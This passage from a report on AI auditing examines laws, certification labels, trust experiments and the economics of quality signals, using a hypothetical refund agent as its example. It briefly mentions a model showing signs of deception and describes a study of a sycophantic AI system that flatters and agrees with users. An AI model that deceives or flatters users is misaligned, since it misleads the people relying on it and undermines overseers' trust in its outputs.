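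This evidence is suggestive but not experimental. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies knew about the photographs before the second test and could have tuned their products to that kind of image. A product can also become better at classifying gender without becoming fairer at anything else. Still, three large improvements in so short a time are hard to attribute to coincidence.

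Newer evidence is more mixed. The DSA audits name the same companies each year, and compliance with several duties improved between the two rounds. But every large platform faces both the publicity and the threat of fines, so there is no comparison group to show whether either caused the improvement. Better audits reduced pollution from factories in Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off their electricity. In the study by Casper and colleagues, publicity alone mostly did not lead to even a visible reply.

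In New York, the prospect of publicity seems to have discouraged companies from publishing audits more than it encouraged them to fix faults. One company told Wright and colleagues that it complied by not using its automated tools for jobs in the city, but still used them elsewhere. This protects applicants in New York from the tools but does not fix any bias in them.

The difference may depend on who controls the result and how easy the fault is to fix. Buolamwini and Gebru bought ordinary access, measured a simple error rate that rivals could cite and journalists could understand, and published it without needing anyone's permission. Retraining on more varied photographs was a fairly obvious fix. By contrast, an employer under Local Law 144 can withhold its audit, and a developer whose model shows signs of deception may not know how to fix it. These explanations are plausible, but no study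 has tested them against each other.

### Duties now arriving

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, goes furthest among the newer laws. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

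The Illinois audits check compliance with rules about catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass even if its model gives customers wrong answers about refunds. How thorough the audits are will depend on how much access auditors get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most third-party evaluators have not yet worked inside developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether safeguards work in practice.

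The EU AI Act relies more on companies to monitor their own systems. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It does not require a yearly outside audit. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Providers must also generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

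Like the Act's logging rules, these duties apply only to high-risk systems. In practice they start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and welfare benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Systems on the market before then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool released in 2026 could therefore stay outside the monitoring duty for years. This gives its provider a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

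In the United States, the federal government has so far preferred promises. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that includes independent audits and internal controls, as reported by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The original text had no deadlines. In December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

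| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team to watch over model safety, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for those controls and, as an aim only, a compliance review by an independent committee of the board |

The commitments are voluntary and set no date for auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the first audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The auditor might then have to wait a month for the internal standards it needs to judge the company's controls.

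## Whether being told of an audit raises trust

Suppose the auditor finds faults in the refund agent, and the shop fixes them and adds a certification label to its checkout page, hoping shoppers will trust the agent more. Researchers have tested the effect of such labels in two ways. Some ask people whether a label would matter to them, and large majorities say it would. Others describe a system with or without a label and compare how much people trust it. The results of those experiments range from a large gain in trust to none.

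### What people say about labels

In the survey of 302 Swiss adults by Scharowski and colleagues, 81.1% said they would prefer to use an AI system with a certification label, and 6% preferred one without. In the same survey, 70.9% said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI system's decision. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result from an earlier survey of people who had used robo-advisers, programs that manage investments automatically. About 71% of them called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser.

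Survey answers like these are a poor guide to behaviour. Few people would tell a researcher that they prefer an unchecked system. A label also costs respondents nothing, whereas a shopper might have to choose between a labelled shop and a cheaper one. Finally, the question draws attention to the label, which a distracted customer may never notice.

People may also have an ideal label in mind. The Swiss participants read about a real one, the Digital Trust Label, and only 55.3% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI.

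### A before-and-after test in Switzerland

Scharowski and colleagues also measured trust directly. They describe their study as the first to show that labels can tell ordinary users that an AI system has passed an audit. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). Participants then read a short description of each system and rated how much they would trust it, from 0 to 100. After reading about the label, they rated the same two systems again, this time on the understanding that both had earned it.

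For the high-stakes systems, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 and willingness to use them rose from 53 to 61. For the low-stakes systems, average trust rose from 66.7 to 73.3 and willingness to use them rose from 72 to 76.

Chance can't explain these rises; the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point gain is about 7 to 11 points. But the study had no control group that rated the systems twice without reading about a label, so something other than the label may have caused part of the gain. Between the two ratings, participants also answered questions about how important the label's criteria were and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI system's decision. Anyone who had just said it would had a reason to give a higher rating the second time, if only to be consistent.

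The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owned the label at the time, paid 2,500 francs towards recruiting a representative sample. The researchers state that independent researchers did all the design, analysis and writing.

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high. The scale may partly explain this, since the low-stakes ratings started higher and had less room to rise. The average gain was 18% of the remaining distance to 100 in the high-stakes cases and 20% in the low-stakes ones. But hiring stands out, with willingness to use the system rising from 36 to 64, compared with 75 to 80 for price comparison.

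The label's criteria did not cover how often the system was right. In separate interviews with 12 people, some noticed this and worried that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust". In the survey, trust in an AI system for medical diagnosis rose even though the label did not show whether the system's diagnoses were correct.

### Three experiments with separate groups

A stronger design is to show the label to one group and not to another. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, and a label raised trust in all three.

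Participants in the first two experiments imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. The first had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, most of them living in Germany. People who saw the label rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who didn't. The second experiment had 232 participants and added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63.

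The effect more than doubled between the two experiments, from 0.95 to 2.06, even though both used the same simple label, imaginary employer and method of recruitment. The difference is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two groups of volunteers must have differed in some other way, and neither figure is a safe estimate for the general public.

The third and most informative experiment had 846 participants, nearly all living in the UK, recruited to match the population by gender, age and ethnicity. Each participant rated two AI systems in turn. One group saw the detailed label on the first system and no label on the second, while the other group saw no labels. Within each group, some people rated systems that screened job and university applications, and others rated systems that recommended music and television series.

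| Average rating, out of 7 | First system, labelled | First system, unlabelled | Second system, after a labelled one | Second system, after an unlabelled one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised trust in the first system's competence by 0.79 points, less than a third of the increase it produced in the second experiment. Whether the system handled job applications or playlists made no measurable difference. Average intention to use the system rose from mild reluctance to 4.04, almost exactly the neutral midpoint of the scale.

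The second row of the table combines benevolence and integrity, two of the grounds for trust in the model by Mayer and colleagues, and includes statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". The label raised these ratings by 0.94 points, at least as much as it raised ratings of competence, even though audits provide little evidence of benevolence. Participants may have formed a better general impression of the system rather than drawing conclusions from what the auditor had checked.

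De Almeida and colleagues argue that the label makes people more willing to use a system by making them trust it. Consistent with this, the label had no significant remaining effect on intention to use the system once they adjusted for trust. But participants rated trust and intention minutes apart in the same questionnaire. Someone in a favourable mood would rate both highly, so the statistics can't show that trust caused the intention.

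Some of the 0.79-point gap in the third experiment may come from people marking down the system described as uncertified. All participants read that some AI systems had received a label for trustworthy AI, and those judging an unlabelled system then read that it "has not received a certification label". The researchers did this so that everyone would know equally well that labels existed, but in practice few shops tell customers that their refund agent is uncertified.

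### Systems without a label

People who had just seen a labelled system rated the next, unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who had seen no label. The first group's intention to use it was also 0.29 points lower. The small difference in trust in its goodwill and integrity could have been due to chance.

People who saw both kinds of system rated the labelled one an average of 1.14 points higher on perceived competence (5.06 versus 3.92). The 0.29-point penalty on the unlabelled system makes up about a quarter of that gap. If a rival's refund agent gets a label, the shop could lose some of its customers' trust even though its own agent hasn't changed.

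As Scharowski and colleagues point out, while labels are voluntary, customers can't tell a system that failed its audit from one that nobody has audited. The penalty for a missing label can therefore be unfair to a small shop that has a good agent but no money for an audit.

Studies of labels on content, rather than on AI systems, have found related effects. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews work on the "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a warning more believable when other items carry one, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles, some of them presented as written by AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written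 profiles.

This suggests that a missing label lowers trust mainly when people expect one. The participants in the British experiment had just read that AI labels existed. Most shoppers have probably never seen one, so an unlabelled refund agent may lose little trust today, but more if labels become common.

### Experiments that found no gain

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally had no effect on how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust was higher only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This exception is hard to interpret, because people who trust institutions may also be quicker to trust software, with or without a seal.

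The same participants wanted verification seals more than any other kind but understood them least. Formal verification proves mathematically that, for every possible input, a program has a certain property, such as never recommending a risky portfolio to a cautious investor. This is much stronger evidence than testing a sample of cases, so one might expect it to inspire more trust.

Tausch and colleagues tested this with 520 people, who imagined investing part of an inheritance through an online bank. One group read about a robo-adviser with no further information. A second group read that a reliable agency had certified the robo-adviser's processes as unbiased, and a third read that a formal proof showed it took customers' preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. The kind of assurance had almost no effect on any outcome except how well people felt they understood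 the adviser, although the researchers had expected trust in the robo-adviser to rise from no information to certification to proof. When the researchers then told participants that the investment had succeeded or failed, trust changed substantially.

Another experiment compared seals with explanations of how an AI system reached its advice. According to OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*, a consultancy's summary of the research, 436 people used an AI breakfast adviser and then saw an explanation, a seal, both or neither. Average trust was 3.86 with the seal alone and 3.89 with neither. The explanation improved people's scores by 0.62 points on an 11-point test of how the adviser worked, but didn't raise their trust. People who saw both scored highest on the test, but their trust didn't rise significantly either.

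The seal on the breakfast adviser might have raised trust slightly, but almost certainly not by as much as the label in the British experiment, which raised trust in competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the four groups were the same size, the 95% interval for the seal's effect on trust runs from about −0.22 to +0.16, and the upper end is a little over a fifth of a standard deviation.

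A fourth experiment had mixed results. In OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, another summary by the consultancy, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53, compared with 3.19) and reported being slightly less vigilant. After they used it, certification no longer had a direct effect on either measure, and the system's reliability mattered most. If a certified system performed badly, people were more disappointed than with an uncertified one, and this lowered their trust.

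### Which certifiers people prefer

If trust in the issuer matters, the shop has to consider who issues its label. Scharowski and colleagues asked participants an open question about who should award a label, and 48.7% of the answers named the government, 37.4% a non-governmental organisation and 5.3% a company.

Other researchers have found the same order of preference. In an online experiment covering four kinds of AI decision, consumers approved most of government certifiers, then non-profit ones, then commercial ones (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024, *A consumer perspective of AI certification*). OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* reports interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups favoured independent organisations and government agencies, and only one lay user supported private companies. The experts were more sceptical of certification in general, and their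 trust depended on how rigorous the process was.

These preferences don't match a market in which companies choose and pay commercial auditors. Participants in the Swiss survey knew the label as the work of a non-profit foundation, but a commercial testing company has since taken it over. A new survey might find that the same label raises trust less, if people noticed the change.

Popular certifiers aren't necessarily competent. The New York City department that enforces the law on hiring tools told the city council that it had no expertise in AI. Blösser and Weihrauch reviewed 16 academic papers on who should certify AI, some of which argue that companies should assess themselves because outside bodies often lack expertise and can't keep up with the technology. Consumers seem to give more weight to a certifier's motives than to its expertise. This is reasonable given how auditors in Gujarat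 behaved when factories paid them, but a certifier needs both independence and skill.

Preferences among certifiers also matter only if people can tell one certifier from another. Amtivo, a certification company, surveyed 1,560 UK adults about trust marks in general, and 31.9% thought they recognised at least one of three marks it had invented. (If people judged the three marks independently, that would be about 12% for each.) 72% had never checked whether a mark was genuine or wouldn't know how. Amtivo benefits if people worry about fake marks, but the result is plausible. Some of the Swiss interviewees compared the situation to organic food, and one of them had counted about 20 organic labels and could hardly tell them apart.

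### Why the results disagree

The results differ partly because some people had more information about the system than others. Participants in the Swiss survey and in the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues read a few sentences about a system they would never use, so the label was one of the few facts they had about its quality. People who had used the breakfast adviser could judge it for themselves, and the seal made no difference. In the experiment with bacteria, the effect was present before people used the system but not afterwards. If so, the shop's label would matter most to new customers and hardly at all to someone whose last three refunds went smoothly.

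Lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, because Tausch and colleagues' participants hadn't used the robo-adviser either, and certification had almost no effect on them. Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that labels might work only up to a "trust tipping point", helping a system that people distrust but adding nothing once trust is high enough. The British experiment gives this idea little support. People had somewhat more confidence in the music recommender than in the system screening job applications, but the label helped both about equally. Neither system started with very high trust, though, so the tipping point may be at a higher level of trust than either had.

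Study design also affects the size of the gain. The Swiss participants rated the same systems before and after reading about the label, so they could see that the researchers were interested in it. This could have exaggerated the effect, but trust rose by only about 0.3 standard deviations, less than in the British experiment, where different people rated the labelled and unlabelled systems. So the lack of a control group, although a real weakness, doesn't explain why some studies found an effect and others didn't.

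How each study described its label may explain more of the difference in results. Before asking participants how much they trusted the system, De Almeida and colleagues told them that a foundation specialising in trustworthy AI had awarded the label, that a panel of experts had checked the system, and that the criteria came from a European Commission expert group. Such a description would very likely have an effect. By contrast, the certificate for the robo-adviser covered only unbiased processes, which is little help to an investor who wants to know whether the adviser makes money, and the seal on the breakfast adviser was new and had no established institution behind it.

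Listing the criteria on the label also helps. In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the detailed label raised trust in competence by 0.55 points more than the simple one. People may still trust a list without understanding it as intended. Of the 12 Swiss interviewees, 11 found that the label's security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only 2 said the same of "fair user interaction". A shop that printed "fair" on its badge might gain trust from customers who each imagined a different kind of fairness, even though the refund auditor had reached no conclusion on fairness.

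Finally, "trust" meant different things in different studies. Scharowski and colleagues asked a single question, while de Almeida and colleagues combined answers to several statements about competence, goodwill and integrity. All of these measures are self-reports. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* criticises the use of self-reports in studies of content labels because they can't separate what people perceive from what they are willing to say. A participant who has just read that experts certified a system may rate it as competent because that seems to be the right answer.

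Studies of labels also disagreed before AI labels existed. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants didn't know or understand them, and a 2016 study in which assurance seals on shopping websites raised trust and eased customers' concerns. On this evidence, the shop could reasonably expect a clearly explained label from a respected issuer to make first-time customers somewhat more trusting, but by much less than the two-point increase in the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues.

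### Old audits, repeated audits and bad results

All of these experiments test a label, which covers only a small part of what customers could learn from recurring audits. None appears to have varied how old the audit was, how many audits the system had passed, or whether the auditor had found faults that the company then repaired. In effect, they all describe a system that passed a check at some unspecified time. The June audit of the refund agent doesn't fit that description because it was missing a week of records and left a question about two districts open.

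In the interview study of 30 people, lay users wanted certifiers to check a system every year, while experts preferred a check whenever the system was updated. The experts' preference suits an AI agent better, but a yearly check is easier for customers to understand because it doesn't require them to know about model versions. The interviewees in Switzerland also thought that a label needed regular updates to stay relevant. These interviews don't show that a recent date on a label would raise trust or that an old one would lower it.

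The closest evidence on bad audit results comes from warning labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered study with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to flatter users and agree with them. Participants saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe ones. A plain notice that they were dealing with AI made no detectable difference, but a warning about the sycophancy or its effects on users lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

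These effects are small. With an effect size of 0.18, a random person from the warned group would be less trusting than a random person from the group without a label about 55% of the time. The warnings also had only a limited effect on how far people followed the system's advice. An audit report that found 14 wrongful refusals might damage trust more than a general warning because it is specific and involves money, or less if it added that the shop had repaid all 14 customers. Nobody can tell which from this study, because the fault was still there and no one had promised to fix it.

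The shop could test this without misleading anyone by randomly dividing its customers into four groups and giving each a different amount of true information: nothing about the audit, the label alone, the label with the date of the audit, or the label with the date, the 14 wrongful refusals and the repairs. It would then ask everyone the same questions about how much they trusted the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the shop would need about 400 answers per group, or 1,600 in all. If one customer in ten replied, that would take about seven weeks.

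## Whether trust follows the quality of the system

The label experiments measured how much people trusted a system, but not whether it deserved that trust. A label that raises trust in bad refund agents as much as in good ones doesn't help customers. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, when George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers don't.

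### What makes a signal credible

Suppose half of the companies renting out refund agents have a good agent, which is worth $10,000 a year to a shop and costs $7,000 a year to provide. The other half have a bad agent, which is worth $2,000 and costs $1,000. Shops that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $6,000. Suppliers of good agents would lose $1,000 a year per shop at that price, so they leave the market. Shops then realise that only bad agents are left, and the price falls to $2,000.

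A certification label can prevent this if it is much cheaper for a good supplier to obtain. Suppose passing the audit costs a good supplier $1,500 a year and a bad one $9,000, and shops pay $10,000 for a labelled agent. The good supplier makes $1,500 in profit. The bad supplier would make nothing with the label but makes $1,000 without it, so it doesn't apply. At these prices, the label works as long as it costs a good supplier less than $3,000 and a bad one more than $8,000.

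If anyone can buy the label for $1,500, both kinds of supplier buy it and shops learn nothing from it. The price of a labelled agent falls back to $6,000, and a good supplier now loses $2,500 a year instead of $1,000.

Real audits separate good from bad less neatly, because some bad agents pass and some good suppliers never apply. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to derive the minimum condition. A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here is how that works for 100 refund agents, 80 of them good:

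| Good agents with the label | Bad agents with the label | Share of labelled agents that are good | Share of unlabelled agents that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 94% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 88% |

In the last row, a shop should prefer an agent *without* the label. This can happen if the certifier barely checks and bad suppliers are the most eager to apply because they gain the most from looking respectable.

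### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a small market of this kind. They recruited 330 people through the online platform Prolific, and each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned £2.50 for taking part and £0.10 for every correct answer, which came to £4.40 on average.

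Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others had partial disclosure, meaning they also saw an accuracy score. The score was high for every good system, but also for a third of the bad ones. Those high-scoring bad systems stood for products that do well on a benchmark and badly on new cases.

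From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The experiment's settings imply these chances of a correct answer for someone who delegates:

| Bad systems in the pool | Picking any system at random | Picking at random among those with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% |

When six systems are bad, delegating is a mistake without the score but sensible if the system has a high score. When nine are bad, delegating is a mistake even to a system with a high score, because three of the four such systems are bad.

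The score helped participants get about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw the scores did not delegate significantly more often than people who saw only names, but they chose better systems. Measuring only how much people used AI would have missed this benefit.

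People were much worse at judging the market as a whole. Although they learned after every decision whether the answer was correct, they kept overestimating the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimating it when there were six or nine. In the worst market, they delegated far too often, with or without the score.

A separate group of 30 people had full disclosure and also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data. This let them identify a good system with certainty, even though nine of the ten were bad. They avoided the bad systems but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they lost about five correct answers out of 30 on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain the low delegation. Five answers were worth only 50 pence, though, so some participants may have preferred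 to do the tasks themselves.

All the scores in this experiment were honest, if incomplete. The participants didn't have to wonder whether a bad system had bought its score.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

Edelman tested how real certifiers perform. TRUSTe was the best-known provider of privacy seals, which websites typically displayed on registration and checkout pages. To find out how the sites actually behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It gave every web form a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

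Among roughly half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of those without the seal. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and in a comparison limited to sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

This is partly because TRUSTe's criteria differed from what the tests measured. TRUSTe required a site to disclose how it used people's data but did not limit how much email it could send. An address given to one certified site received 485 emails a week because the site shared it, which its privacy policy permitted. Consumers probably took the seal as a general sign of decency, much as people in the label experiments rated a certified system higher on goodwill.

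Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of their own practices. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. Like most AI auditors, it was also paid by the companies it certified.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to make changes before receiving the seal. These figures show that certification took some effort, but not that it was harder for bad sites than for good ones, which is what matters to a buyer.

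The seal's quality also seems to have declined over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed the later tests, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the old lists by how the sites behaved years afterwards. Between 2000 and 2006, the share of bad sites nearly doubled, but the number of certified sites did not fall. Edelman attributes this to some consumers learning slowly, which lets the worse sites that join later benefit from the good reputation of the first members.

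A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It had three dozen privacy rules and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) failed the tests. With so few failures, the advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance, and among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's sites were estimated to do worse than uncertified ones. BBBOnLine's careful reviews were also slow. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman counted, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

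In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had claimed on its website that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said this was less than 10% of the rechecks it carried out in that period. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check, while its fee for a single site could reach $7,999 a year. In March 2015 the FTC approved the final order, which forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

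Visitors to those sites saw the same seal whether or not the recheck had happened. The refund agent's customers would be in the same position if the shop kept its badge after the supplier replaced the model.

### Grades and badges that improved quality

Results have been better in other markets. In a review of earlier research, Erlei and colleagues report that restaurants improved their hygiene when customers could easily see their inspection grades, and that diners moved towards restaurants with higher grades. Published ratings of health insurance plans changed which plans people joined.

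In theory, sellers shouldn't need a law to make them publish, because of a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four shops have agents that wrongly refuse 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of valid requests, and any shop can prove its figure for free. The best shop publishes. Customers assume that the other three average 3%, so the shop with 2% gains by publishing too. The shop with 3% then follows, and customers can work out the last shop's figure from its silence.

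Sellers often publish only flattering figures or hide bad ones among details. Studies of nutrition labels found that makers of healthier food volunteered the information, while others often didn't. They also found that compulsory labels exposed the less healthy products and changed what people bought. New York's hiring audits are more like the voluntary labels, because employers could in effect choose not to publish them.

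Published grades can also backfire. Report cards on healthcare providers influenced patients' choices, but they gave providers a reason to avoid patients who were likely to do badly. The shop could similarly lower its agent's error rate by passing every difficult claim to an employee. This might help customers, but the lower rate wouldn't mean the agent had become more accurate.

eBay's badge for top-rated sellers is a closer parallel to a recurring audit. Sifat and Alam, in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, summarise a 2025 study of the badge by Xiang Hui, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu. The badge used to depend heavily on buyers' reviews, so sellers could lose it through no fault of their own, for example because of a courier strike. eBay switched to measures that sellers control more directly, such as shipping on time and resolving claims.

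Sellers improved on the new measures, especially sellers close to the cut-off for the badge, and many adjusted their effort to stay just above it. A supplier whose refund agent must err in at most 2% of cases might likewise stop improving it once the error rate falls to 1.9%. The researchers recommend watching for declines in anything the badge doesn't measure.

eBay did not explain the new criteria to buyers, but buyers' trust followed them to some extent. In product categories where the measures closely matched customers' own satisfaction, buyers were more likely to choose sellers with the badge and to return to eBay within six months. Where the match was weaker, the badge had less influence. This is probably the best evidence that customers can learn what a badge is worth. However, they learned it by receiving parcels. A shopper who gets a refund refused can't easily tell whether the refusal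 was correct, so the same learning would be slower for a refund agent.

The badge also worked because buyers saw it in the search results. Detailed ratings were already available on sellers' profiles, and fewer than 1% of buyers looked at them.

### What business buyers gain from audits

A shop that rents its refund agent can read the full audit report rather than just look at a badge, ask which model version the auditor tested, and refuse to sign until the supplier agrees to an annual audit. It can also ask for a guarantee, which is itself a signal of quality. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and the supplier promises to pay $45 for every wrong decision. An agent that errs in 1% of cases would cost its supplier $4,500 a month, and one that errs in 5% would cost $22,500, so the supplier of a bad agent can't afford to make the promise. Someone would still have to count the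 errors, and an independent auditor could do it. TRUSTe's terms, by contrast, prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

No study seems to have measured whether an audit of an AI system helps its supplier get more sales, better contract terms or cheaper insurance. Companies with a commercial interest claim that it does. KPMG advertises that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, speeds up sales to large companies. The audit firm A-LIGN predicts in *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* that the certificate will be "table stakes" within two years. It bases this prediction on the questions that sales teams are hearing from prospective customers. The accelerator Y Combinator (2026) lists a start-up that bundles certification of AI agents with liability insurance, but the listing has no figures on premiums.

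Vendors' figures for older standards are hard to take seriously. A-LIGN's *The Business Case for Compliance* credits ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, with "unlocking" an average of $2.2 million in revenue from customers. The same article gives the average new revenue from compliance as $250 million to $770 million, over a hundred times as much. Measuring the effect would require comparing certified companies with similar companies that had no certificate.

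Researchers have made such comparisons for older ISO certificates, which also cover a company's management processes. Several favour certification:

- Javorcik and Sawada matched Slovenian companies with similar uncertified ones, using data from 1987 to 2006, and found that certification under the quality standard ISO 9000 raised sales and exports.
- Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than matched companies, and the survivors' sales grew faster.
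- Podrecca (2022), in *Information security and value creation*, found that 143 US-listed companies became more profitable and productive after certification under ISO/IEC 27001. The evidence on their sales was only partly positive.

Investors also seem to approve of security certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that share prices rose by more than expected after 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification. The rise reflects either what shareholders expected customers to do or how they rated the company's security, so it doesn't measure customers' trust.

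The largest recent study, *The economic value of accredited management systems certification* (Li, Moffat and Kneller, 2026), is less encouraging. It linked UK certification records to the accounts of 34,583 companies with ISO 9001 certificates. Certified companies had higher revenue than others, but much of the difference arose because larger and better-run companies are more likely to seek certification. The estimated short-run effect of a first certificate on revenue was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Companies that were already certified had higher revenue than uncertified ones through Brexit and the pandemic, although good management could also explain part of this. The weak short-run result is more believable because the study was published by UKAS, which accredits British certifiers.

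If customers valued a certificate highly, a company that lost it should suffer financially. *The financial impact of a withdrawn ISO 9001 certificate* compared 143 Portuguese companies that had lost theirs with similar companies and found no significant difference in sales growth or profitability. Some of these companies may have dropped the certificate because their customers didn't ask for it. A sample of this size could also miss a small effect.

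In a 2012 survey that Li and colleagues cite, 32% of certified companies had sought certification because customers required it. Such a requirement can affect who wins a contract without affecting anyone's trust, because the buyer's procurement office may need the certificate for its files and never read it.

The allegations against Delve, which the company denies, illustrate the danger. According to Inc., certificates such as SOC 2 can decide whether a supplier wins a large contract, and Delve promised to obtain them in days. Delve told the magazine in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers, and The Tech (2026) reports that it quickly reached a valuation of $300 million. If hundreds of reports were near-identical, as alleged, a buyer who read one carefully would not have noticed, because the similarity appears only when someone compares many reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations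 Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it.

### When trust replaces checking

One purpose of an audit is to save customers the trouble of checking for themselves. Suppose the agent refuses a refund of $45, and it takes a shopper $2 worth of time to read the policy and get a wrongful refusal reversed. If 10% of refusals are wrongful, checking is worth $4.50 on average, so the shopper should do it. If only 1% are, it is worth $0.45 and the shopper can skip it. But if a label leads the shopper to believe the rate is 1% when it is still 10%, skipping the check loses an average of $2.50 per refusal.

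*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as reduced checking and models its consequences mathematically. Users deal repeatedly with companies that make either safe or unsafe AI systems. The model gives companies an extra cost for making a safe system and users a cost for checking. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and others check and stop using it if they find it unsafe. One type of user checks every time until it has seen several good results in a row, and then checks only occasionally. With a threshold of three good results and a 10% chance of checking after that, such a user would make 3.7 checks on average over ten rounds, instead of ten.

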